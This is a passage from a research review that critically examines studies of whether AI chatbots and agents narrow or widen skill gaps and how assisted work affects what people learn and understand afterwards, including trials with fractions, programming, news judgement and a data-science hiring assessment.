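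Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, digital literacy and reading ability held the weaker pupils back. A child who reads slowly, for example, will get through fewer of a text-based tutor's questions in one lesson. But because pupils shared devices, the researchers couldn't link each pupil's conversations to their test score.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, looked for a divide along several lines. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use any resource except large language models. On a final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56 percent and the other group 48 percent.

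The benefit of ChatGPT did not differ detectably by students' grades (p = 0.59) or prior knowledge of the subject (p = 0.2). Students gained more from ChatGPT when they had more AI fluency, which Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence. Among students who knew little of the subject, the fluent ones gained a great deal and the others much less.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers measured this skill. The list of survey questions includes it among the things students rated themselves on, but the results section states that students were never asked to rate it and that the measure came from their behaviour. If students did rate themselves, the new divide may partly reflect differences in confidence. The choice of subject also makes the result harder to interpret, because someone who uses language models well probably already knows something about them.

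Anand and Idan also conclude that AI "compressed" the old academic inequalities, which their data don't show. The trial detected no difference in benefit by prior knowledge, but it was too small to rule one out. The standard error for a difference in effect between two halves of a sample is twice that for the average effect, so the trial could easily have missed a difference as large as the whole average benefit of ChatGPT. An exploratory analysis even suggests the opposite of compression. Without AI, students who started with little knowledge improved the most and so partly caught up, but with ChatGPT they caught up less.

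The trial also lost twenty students from the group without AI and nine from the ChatGPT group, and the analysis covers only those who finished. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but the students who stayed may not have been. Anthropic's comparison of long-standing users with new ones has a similar problem.

Some beginners in the ChatGPT group also received a map of the topics with a suggested order. They averaged 45 percent on the exam, compared with 38 percent for beginners who had only ChatGPT, and their scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22. The map seemed to help the least fluent students most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The evidence for the map is weak (p between 0.05 and 0.10), but it suggests a simple way to help people who don't know what to ask.

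### Materials that a tutor had checked

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a first-year economics course at a British university in which students didn't have to ask the AI anything. In 2024/25 the lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn the slides and readings for the second part of the course into podcasts, answers to common questions, and study guides with quizzes. A graduate teaching assistant the students knew checked everything, regenerated what was vague or wrong, and put her name to it. The first part of the course had no such materials, and neither part had them the year before.

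Dang and Nguyen's study, which was not a randomised trial, compared the change in marks between the two years in one part of the course with the change in the other part. Each part carried 50 marks, and each year had 85 students.

| Average mark | Part 1, never had the materials | Part 2, had them in 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 35.87 | 34.12 |
| 2024/25 | 34.26 | 34.85 |
| Change | −1.61 | +0.73 |

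The estimated benefit is 0.73 + 1.61 = 2.34 marks, and most of it comes from the fall in Part 1. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the materials, Part 2 marks would have fallen as much as Part 1 marks did. About three quarters of the benefit went to the lowest fifth of marks. The number of marks below 30, the boundary for the degree class that most graduate employers look for, fell from 20 to 9 in Part 2 and rose from 6 to 16 in Part 1. The change in low marks still appears when Dang and Nguyen remove the weakest students of the earlier year, but the average benefit does not.

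Students may have moved revision time from Part 1 to the part with the podcasts, which would produce similar figures even if nobody learned more overall. Marks in the two parts became more closely correlated, which is some evidence against this, but the change was not statistically significant.

The study also cannot show that checking changed who gained. No group received the same podcasts unchecked, so weaker students may simply have benefited from recordings they could replay while travelling. Interviews with 36 students suggest that the tutor's name mattered to them. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (teaching assistant). The tutor's work took about half an hour a week. Dang and Nguyen propose a trial that would settle the question by randomly assigning students to checked or unchecked versions of the same material.

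### Who supplies the judgement

Dang and Nguyen use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a person needs to tell good AI output from bad. They argue that AI widens gaps when users have to judge the output themselves, because weaker users have less of the necessary knowledge, and narrows gaps when the judging has already been done for them, for example by a tutor or by a developer who trains an assistant on the work of the best employees.

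A small invented calculation shows what this argument needs. Suppose that a novice working alone gets a task right 50 percent of the time and an expert 80 percent. With AI, the novice accepts whatever it produces. The expert notices a share c of the AI's mistakes and then does those tasks alone. If the AI is right with probability p, the novice succeeds with probability p, and the expert is ahead by

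(1 − p) × c × 0.8

If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the expert notices half of its mistakes, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 4. If the AI is right only 40 percent of the time, both people do worse than they would alone, but the gap still narrows to 24 points. At that accuracy, the gap would widen only if the expert noticed more than 62.5 percent of the mistakes. Having to judge the output therefore widens a gap only when the AI is often wrong and experts are good at noticing its mistakes.

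The studies fit the argument unevenly.

| Study | Who had to judge the AI's output | What happened to the gap | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Users, but the tasks needed little judgement | Narrowed | Good |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Users, with suggestions based on the best workers' chats | Narrowed | Fairly good |
| Otis and colleagues | Users | Widened | Good |
| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, misleading case | Users | Unknown, average results fell | Unclear |
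| Google and Fab AI | Users, with lessons planned by teachers | Widened | Poor |
| Anand and Idan | Users | Widened by AI fluency, no detectable change by prior knowledge | Partial |
| Dang and Nguyen | A tutor | Probably narrowed | Good, but checking not tested separately |

The Kenyan experiment supports the argument best, because the researchers could rule out differences in the questions and the advice. The customer-support study supports it less clearly than it seems to. Workers adopted only 38 percent of the suggestions on average, so they were constantly judging them, yet the least skilled gained most. Workers who followed the suggestions more closely also gained more. This makes sense if most of the suggestions were good, but then the quality of the AI explains the gains as much as who judges it does.

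The results from Sierra Leone fit this explanation least well. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, and Gemini mostly asked questions, so pupils had few answers to accept or reject. Counting reading and motivation as part of the burden would make the concept broad enough to fit almost any result in which gaps widened. In the Texas trial, students who had to judge ChatGPT's explanations themselves should have gained more if they already knew the subject, but the researchers detected no such difference. They did find a divide by AI fluency, and because their measure of fluency includes checking output, that divide may partly reflect differences in judgement.

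Once the results are known, it is also easy to decide who supplied the judgement in a way that fits them. If the weakest customer-support workers had lost ground, a reader could have blamed the need to choose among suggestions. To test the argument fairly, researchers would have to classify tasks by who supplies the judgement before seeing who gains.

The results may also differ because the studies measured different things. A weak writer can submit ChatGPT's prose, but a pupil sitting an exam has to understand fractions without Gemini's help. AI could therefore narrow gaps in assisted work while widening gaps in learning. This would explain the results from the writing trial and Sierra Leone, but not those for the entrepreneurs, where the gap widened even though they had the assistant throughout, or for the economics students, where the gap in exam marks narrowed.

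### From chatbots to agents

*Who the Agent Rewards* contrasts the assistants of 2023, which narrowed gaps, with the agents of 2026, which it says widen them. Its main evidence about agents is Anthropic's session records, which can't show whether agents widened the experts' lead because they include nobody working without the agent. In the writing trial, people who had written better unaided still tended to score slightly better with ChatGPT, even though the gap had narrowed.

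Trials of AI programming tools have had mixed results. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, the research organisation METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 real tasks, which 16 experienced developers carried out on software they knew well. The developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, but it made them 19 percent slower. All of them were experts, so the trial can't measure a gap between experts and novices, but it shows that good judgement doesn't guarantee a gain, since checking and repairing the AI's code also takes time. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, programmers finished a small, standard task 56 percent faster with it, and the less experienced gained more.

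Lobentanzer argues that checking is harder for junior programmers, who may accept a flawed suggestion or spend far too long reviewing it. This is plausible, and it may matter more with agents, because a user who sees only the finished product has more choices to check and less idea where they are. Most of the chatbot tasks fitted into one short prompt, whereas people often give agents vaguer goals. But an agent can also test its own work and ask about the landscaper. When it does, it supplies some of the judgement that a novice lacks.

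Whether an agent narrows or widens the gap could depend on how reliable it is over many steps. In the invented example, suppose the agent makes twelve decisions, each right 95 percent of the time, and a single wrong one spoils the result. The agent then succeeds 54 percent of the time. If experts notice nine failures in ten, they succeed 87 percent of the time, so novices and experts both do better than they would alone, but the gap grows from 30 percentage points to 33. If each decision is right 99 percent of the time, the gap falls to about 8 points. Findings about who gains may therefore not hold for newer models. This includes findings from the older trials, which used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since a case that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023 may be easy for a current model.

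The direct test would be a trial that randomly assigns agents among both novices and experts. Lobentanzer's review, from February 2026, contains no such trial, and none appears to have been published since. Such a trial may also be getting harder to run. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, METR could no longer trust the results of a later experiment because so many developers were unwilling to do tasks without AI. If the people who refuse are the ones who gain most from AI, a trial without them will underestimate its benefits. If they are also mostly experts, the trial will underestimate how much AI widens the gap.

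## Experiments on what people know after AI has helped them

Most trials of who gains from AI measure the work people produce with it. To find out what those people know themselves, researchers have to test them without AI. Usually, they randomly assign participants to practise a task with or without AI, then test everyone unassisted.

These experiments compare people who practised with AI to people who practised alone, so a lower score in the AI group may only mean that its members learned less. Suppose both groups would score 40 percent before practice, and afterwards the group that practised alone scores 70 percent and the AI group scores 55. The AI group has learned half as much as the other group, but it hasn't lost any skill. A score below 40 would be a loss, but researchers can detect that only if they also test people before the practice.

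### Fractions without the chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this design with 1,222 Americans recruited online. (Brian Christian also signed the broad warning of June 2026.) In the first, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems, from 3/5 + 1/4 up to problems with several operations. About half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. A session took about 13 minutes, so the group with AI had it for roughly ten.

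Participants could also press a "skip" button. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision not to try, and the skip rate as a measure of giving up.

The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people and a short pretest. The third gave 201 people reading questions in the style of the SAT, the American college admissions test. They answered five questions with or without AI and then three alone. The table gives the results on the final three problems. The effect size d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

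| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Effect size for solving (d) | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Skipped, after AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a person with the assistant could solve three without understanding fractions. This rule and a few failed attention checks removed 26 percent of the comparison group but only 3 percent of the AI group. If everyone excluded would have failed every test problem, counting them would bring both groups' averages to about 55 percent and eliminate the effect. The true bias is surely smaller, but nobody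 can say by how much.

Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to remove this problem by excluding people based on the pretest. The two groups then lost similar shares of their participants, and the effect was less than half as large. Since this experiment also had the most participants, its six-point difference is the best of the three estimates. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24), so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores.

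Liu and colleagues counted skipped questions as wrong, so a lower score could reflect skipping more, knowing less, or both. Of the problems people attempted in the second experiment, the AI group got about 79 percent right and the comparison group about 83 percent. On the reading questions, the figures were about 83 and 90 percent. Skipping therefore explains only part of the AI group's lower scores.

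Liu and colleagues suggest that ten minutes with a chatbot makes people give up because quick answers change their sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. Another possible explanation is that participants, who were paid a flat fee, saw little point in doing themselves what the chatbot had done a minute earlier. In the second experiment the comparison group lost a sidebar too, but theirs contained only worked solutions they had already seen, so they lost much less when it was removed. A person who skips a fraction problem in these circumstances might still persist with a problem at work.

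### Asking for answers or for explanations

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mostly used the assistant to get answers, 27 percent said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12 percent said they hadn't used it. So for most people in this setting, AI displaced effort, as the model of knowledge collapse assumes. On the test, people who had asked for answers solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints and 89 percent for people who hadn't used the assistant.

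These people chose how to use the assistant, so the differences in their scores may reflect how they already differed. The non-users scored 12 points higher than the comparison group, although neither group had used AI. They must have been better at fractions or more motivated, in ways that three easy pretest problems didn't reveal. The people who asked for answers may have been weaker to begin with.

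Because access to AI was randomly assigned, its average effect can serve as a rough check. Access lowered scores by six points on average. If that loss fell entirely on the 61 percent who asked for answers, they lost an average of about ten points, close to the 12 points by which they trailed the comparison group. Asking for answers could thus account for nearly all of the harm, provided that AI neither helped nor hurt the people who asked for hints.

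A trial with programmers found a similar divide. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who regularly wrote Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks and were told to finish as fast as possible. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

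The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the conclusion is the same. Anthropic supported the work through its fellowship programme. It sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

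The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time (p = 0.39). The comparison slightly favors the group without it, because four of those 26 people ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with the assistant finished. But some participants spent many minutes using the assistant, including up to 11 minutes composing questions.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The median person without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the median person with AI. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors. This makes sense, since someone who has never seen a particular error message has no reason to find out what causes it.

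Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted AI users by what they did.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and coded alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
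| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as people without AI, or better. But these groups are very small, and it is unclear what caused the difference. Confusion about Trio may lead a programmer both to keep asking for fixes and to fail the quiz. Still, the two people with the highest scores also let AI write their code. They differed from the people who fully delegated mainly in what they asked afterwards, and those questions used up the time that delegation had saved. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it didn't make much difference to quiz scores.

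How well people perform with AI is a poor guide to what they know afterward. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people's results with AI systematically overestimated how well they did without it. Once the AI was gone, those who had asked it for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

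Access to AI can also improve what people know. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes. Participants who had been given an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when working without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. If what people ask for matters this much, the average effect in any trial will depend on how many participants want to understand the subject and how many want to finish quickly. Shen and Tamkin told all their participants to hurry, which may have pushed them towards delegating the work, although 21 of the 25 AI users whose screens they could watch asked for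 at least one explanation.

### The same facts as a summary or as links

Even a person who wants to learn may learn less from a finished explanation than from putting one together. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested this in seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic from either a chatbot or a web search, then wrote advice about it for a friend. Chatbot users reported shallower knowledge and wrote less informative advice. In one experiment, 1,501 other people read the advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET (2025), these readers found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

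To rule out omissions by the chatbot as the cause, Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts in one version of the experiment, either as a summary or as web links. The people who read the summary still came away with shallower knowledge. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, a research digest from Stanford, reports that the difference also remained when the summaries included live links. Melumad and Yun attribute it to the work of deciding what to read, comparing the sources and combining them, which a summary makes unnecessary.

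The experiments measured depth less directly than a quiz would. They relied on participants' own reports, human judges and software that analysed the text, as Science News Explores describes in *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. Someone may write thin advice because they know little or because they don't make the effort to write down what they know. PsyPost notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice and that people with a personal stake might behave differently. The experiments also compare two ways of looking things up, and a person who would otherwise have looked nothing up may well learn something from the summary.

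An agent's report resembles the summary in this experiment, and its log resembles the links. If the result carries over, a garden shop owner who reads a one-page report about her forecast will understand it less well than one who pieces it together from the log, even if the report leaves out nothing important. But few owners would read the log, so without the report most would probably have no explanation.

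### How long the loss lasts

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their results don't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The MIT Media Lab experiment on judging news, reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), lasted four weeks. The researchers recruited 105 people and analysed the 67 who completed three sessions, two weeks apart, and passed the attention checks. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged it again. They then judged new items alone.

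The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points during the conversations. But when people judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

MIT News wrongly describes this as a decline from before the study started. The higher score comes from the end of the first session, when people had already talked to the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI use, is the better measure of a lasting change. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but that difference could easily be due to chance (the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

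Rani and colleagues conclude that people became dependent or tired shortly after using the chatbot and partly recovered between sessions. The study had no group without AI, so the researchers can't separate the chatbot's effect from boredom with a third 40-minute session or from harder items in week 4. A safer conclusion is that people were no better at spotting fakes by themselves at the start of the last session, after discussing eight items with a chatbot that explained its reasons.

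People may not notice when they aren't learning. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as having come to trust the AI and believe it was teaching them, though the group as a whole did not improve. They also classed 14 as having gradually become dependent on it. These labels are loose, however. The paper cites the same remarks by one participant as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism.

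*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) has a longer follow-up than Liu and colleagues' study and includes a group without AI. Students with AI finished one of the programming tasks in 5.9 minutes instead of 11.4, but scored lower on a quiz about the content both immediately and 48 hours later. In the first question, students had to recall a line of code from their own submission. Right after the session, 85 percent of the 26 students without AI recalled a line accurately, compared with 48 percent of the 29 with AI. Two days later, the gap had narrowed to 65 versus 45 percent, but the share of AI users who couldn't recall any line had risen from 24 to 41 percent, while it stayed at 4 percent in the other group. Remembering a line is a small part of understanding a program, but a student who remembers nothing of their submission is unlikely to be able to explain it.

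Researchers know much less about the effects over months and years. *The calculator analogy*, a philosophical paper about the use of language models in education, notes that long-term studies don't yet exist. In medicine, a 2025 study found that doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies got worse at detecting cancer on their own. This is closer to evidence of a real loss of skill, because the doctors had the skill to begin with, but the study was observational and the AI was a tool for analysing images. A ten-minute experiment can't show whether small effects build up with daily use, as Liu and colleagues fear, or whether people adjust as the novelty wears off.

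### Chatbots that ask instead of telling

If the harm comes from receiving answers, an AI that withholds them might avoid it. Rani and colleagues looked for signs of this by having a language model label each conversation for 21 strategies, such as asking guiding questions or telling the user to check sources, and correlating the strategies with people's accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.18) and higher accuracy afterwards (r = 0.29). Asking people how confident they were correlated with lower accuracy afterwards (r = −0.42). Danry told MIT News that an AI that tells people the answer is more likely to foster reliance, while one that asks questions is better at getting them to learn, though more slowly.

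The data are a weak basis for this advice. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly with people's accuracy before the conversations (r = 0.46). Rani and colleagues suggest that the questions taught people something that lasted into later sessions, but the chatbot may equally have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task and needed less correction. The 21 strategies and three measures of accuracy also allow up to 63 correlations, and about three would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The correlation between guiding questions and later accuracy had p = 0.047.

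Experiments in which researchers choose the design are more informative. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised maths with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A tutor version that guided students through the steps partly prevented the harm. In Sierra Leone, Google's chatbot mostly asked questions, and pupils learned more on average, although the stronger ones gained most.

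Reviews of AI in education are even more positive. *The calculator analogy* summarises four meta-analyses from 2025 that associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 randomised trials of personalised learning aids, with 955 students in total, and finds that the aids raised knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low, and the trials disagree so much that the predicted range for a new trial runs from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88.

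These gains don't contradict the losses that Liu and colleagues or Shen and Tamkin found. Learning aids are designed to teach, and the students who use them generally want to learn. People who use an assistant at work want to get the job done, and a chatbot that answers their question with another question gets in the way. Liu and colleagues doubt that Socratic chatbots, which teach by asking questions, will help more than marginally, since people will still be tempted to get the answer. Smaller interventions might irritate people less. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to consider their own thinking, reduces how much thinking they hand to an assistant. This doesn't show that they learn more, because people can put in more effort without learning the right thing.

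### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who know little about a subject can still protect themselves if they realise how little they know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how AI answers affect that awareness. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text and a model that got them wrong almost every time, so the results concern wrong AI advice and are of little use for judging how people do with good advice.

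In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36 and 44 percent of the questions without AI, and 6 and 3 percent when they could press a button to see the AI's answer. In another experiment, confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 30 without AI and 76 with it. Across the three experiments that scored answers, people who had no money at stake got 27.5 percent of the questions right without AI and 9.2 percent with it. AI users attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

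Financial stakes helped only a little. In the second of these three experiments, some people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder on every question. Among people who could consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it less often and got more questions right than those without. But they still declined to answer only 8 percent of the questions, compared with 41 percent among people without AI.

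Because of this behavior, a person with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, based on the average results, while a person without it would lose about 3 cents. The advice also affected people when they didn't seek it out. When it appeared automatically and nothing was at stake, people declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, compared with 35 percent without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain why people stopped declining to answer, because the advice was wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because the participants didn't know it was wrong. Somebody who has found chatbots reliable about films has a good reason to answer, and newer models got most of these questions right when the researchers tried them. The experiments show how people behave when they trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. If the AI were usually right, people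 would often be correct to stop saying "I don't know", and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested that case.

These experiments also didn't test anyone afterwards without AI, so the results don't show whether people lose knowledge or judgement in the long term. The results matter for the understanding gap because admitting ignorance often makes people look further. A garden shop owner who doesn't know why last June was so good might check her invoices and find the landscaper's order. She may never wonder about it if an agent has already given her a plausible number.

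### Do tests without AI measure the right skills?

Someone who will always have AI may not need to do well without it. Schools let pupils use calculators, and few people now worry that this weakens their long division. On this view, the experiments measure the loss of skills that are becoming obsolete and miss the new skills people acquire, such as giving an AI clear instructions.

The objection is strongest against the fraction experiments, which tested something a calculator can do. Liu and colleagues reply that people need to master fractions before they can learn algebra. That is a good reason to worry about children, but the participants were paid adults who had presumably finished learning algebra long ago. The objection is weaker against the reading questions, because a person who can't follow two short arguments will have trouble judging an AI's account of them.

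Shen and Tamkin anticipated this objection. They left out questions about writing code, which they expect to matter less, and tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand the library's concepts. People need these skills to check an AI's work, and the AI group fell furthest behind in finding errors. But a quiz measures the ability to supervise AI only indirectly. A more direct test would give both groups AI work containing a deliberate mistake and see who finds it. This would also credit the AI group for anything it had learned about working with AI.

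Tests without AI can also distinguish people whose assisted work looks the same. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming that doesn't enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked them to the entrants of two international contests that supervise people in person and prohibit AI. The patterns are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside their practice and excluding people who used it instead of practising. Yao observed elite programmers without assigning anyone to use AI, but an employer who sees only assisted work has the same difficulty telling people apart.

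A ban on AI is also hard to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, some despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this by switching to another recruitment platform and recording screens. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use other tools, but some people in either group may have ignored the request, which makes the estimates less certain.

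### What might change with agents

All five main studies used chatbots or single AI-written answers, and none gave participants an agent that carried out a whole task. Liu and colleagues put GPT-5 in a sidebar, Shen and Tamkin and the MIT group both used chat assistants built on GPT-4o, Melumad and Yun used summaries from language models, and Marcoccia and colleagues mostly showed people short answers that a model had written earlier. The user study in *(Im)Paired Programming* involved a coding agent, but it compared novices with experts, and novices would probably understand less with any tool.

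Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than the assistant they tested, and call their result a lower bound on how much thinking people hand over. Their participants still had to divide up the task, decide what to ask and put the code in place. Some reread the instructions several times while writing a question, and may have learned from doing so. An agent needs only one request. It also runs its own code and fixes many of its own errors, so its user would get less practice fixing errors, which seems to have taught the comparison group most. If every AI user in the trial had scored like the four who had the assistant write everything, the gap on the quiz would have been 28 points instead of 17. That figure is only a rough guide, because four people is a small sample and they may have been the least interested in learning Trio.

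The argument for a smaller effect is that agents may save people enough time to learn. The four delegators finished only three and a half minutes sooner than people without AI, which isn't enough time to learn anything else. Perplexity estimates that its agent saves almost four hours on an average task. A user who spent one of those hours asking the agent to explain its choices might understand the result better than someone who had struggled through the work alone. She might also use the time to learn about something she finds more valuable, such as her suppliers, in which case a test on forecasting would measure only what she had lost.

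People may not spend the time that way. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), many developers said that AI tools let them expand their skills more quickly, but they also worried about gaps in their knowledge and about relying on the tools too much. They gave these impressions before agents were common. In the laboratory, most of Liu and colleagues' participants took the answer and moved on, but they had nothing to gain from learning fractions and could leave once they finished.

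## Observing and interviewing people who work with agents

Researchers can watch people work with an agent to find out whether they use the time it saves to understand its work. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work, and researchers record their voices and screens. If a session log shows that a user accepted a piece of code, the recording can show that she did so because she didn't know what else to do.

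These studies are small because each session takes an hour or two and somebody then has to analyse the recordings. Small studies are good at revealing that a problem exists. If one user in ten has a certain difficulty, a random sample of 31 people has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. Small studies are much worse at showing how common a problem is. If 10 of 20 participants ignore the agent's log, the true share of users who do so could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent, and that range assumes a random sample, which volunteers from one company are not. People may also be more careful when talking to a researcher than they are at their own desks.

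### A hiring assessment with an agent

Iqbal and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same data-science hiring assessment. There were five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes and used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The task was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text. The data contained no record of who had left. Participants learned this from the instructions and had to invent a reasonable substitute.

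Two graders scored each notebook for completeness (whether it had the required parts) and validity (whether it avoided common mistakes in preparing the data and in building and testing the model). The researchers also checked whether participants understood their own notebooks, for example whether they knew which model they had used and what had replaced the missing record. They classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on self-rated data-science experience and skills.

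| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what information their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Built a circular model, among those who built one | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Iqbal and colleagues also rated, on a five-point scale, how much of the decision-making each participant kept. People who kept more of it finished less of the task (a rank correlation of −0.59) but understood more of what they had (0.73).

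### One finished notebook

One of the novices, a senior designer identified as P13, shows how someone can complete a whole task without understanding the work. Before the session, he rated himself a 4 on the five-point scale, meaning he leads and the AI assists. He then sent the agent only two prompts. In the first, he pasted in the entire brief and asked for a plan. In the second, after the agent had built the notebook, he pasted in the list of required outputs and asked whether the prototype included them all.

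His notebook scored 100 percent for completeness, but he scored zero for understanding. He couldn't explain how his model worked, and he hadn't realised that the record of leavers was missing, even though the text he pasted included this. He did know that finishing wasn't enough, and said that "to complete the task well is a different question entirely."

His model was also circular, an error that data scientists call label leakage. Suppose that, because nobody knows who left, the agent makes up a rule that marks everyone with more than 30 hours of meetings a week as a leaver. It then trains a model to predict these marks from data that include meeting hours. The model reproduces the 30-hour rule and appears almost perfectly accurate, but it has learned nothing about who resigns.

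P13's second prompt was unlikely to reveal this, because the notebook contained everything on the list. He would have had to ask how the agent had decided who counted as a leaver, and whether the model's inputs included the same information. A very high accuracy score might also have made a data scientist suspicious.

Eleven of the 15 notebooks with a working model had this error, and none of the people who submitted them, including four experts, noticed it. Only two participants, both data scientists, noticed the error or deliberately avoided it. The language model that helped the graders sometimes missed it too.

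Reading more of the agent's output didn't necessarily help. Two other designers read a lot of it, and one tried to go line by line, but both scored only 38 percent for validity. One said she could not "really pick out issues, but I will keep reading".

In a separate exercise, participants looked for planted errors in another analysis without using AI. Seventy percent noticed that it wrongly excluded people who didn't use the product. But nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. People therefore overlook this kind of error even when they aren't working with an agent. Agents may make the problem worse by producing more analysis for people to check.

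### What experts gave up in order to check

The four participants who criticised the agent's work most closely were all experts, and their notebooks were on average 16 percent complete. One of them, data scientist P20, understood everything he had built but had completed only an eighth of the task. He wanted to explore the data himself because this gives him "a mental map" that leads to new ideas.

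Expertise didn't guarantee understanding, however. Three of the eight experts scored zero. P16, a data scientist with more than ten years' experience, handed the work to three subagents, which are agents that another agent directs. He looked at none of their intermediate work and ran out of time before he could review the result. Working slowly didn't guarantee understanding either. P17, another designer, spent the session asking the agent good questions about the method, but built almost nothing and couldn't remember the specifics afterwards.

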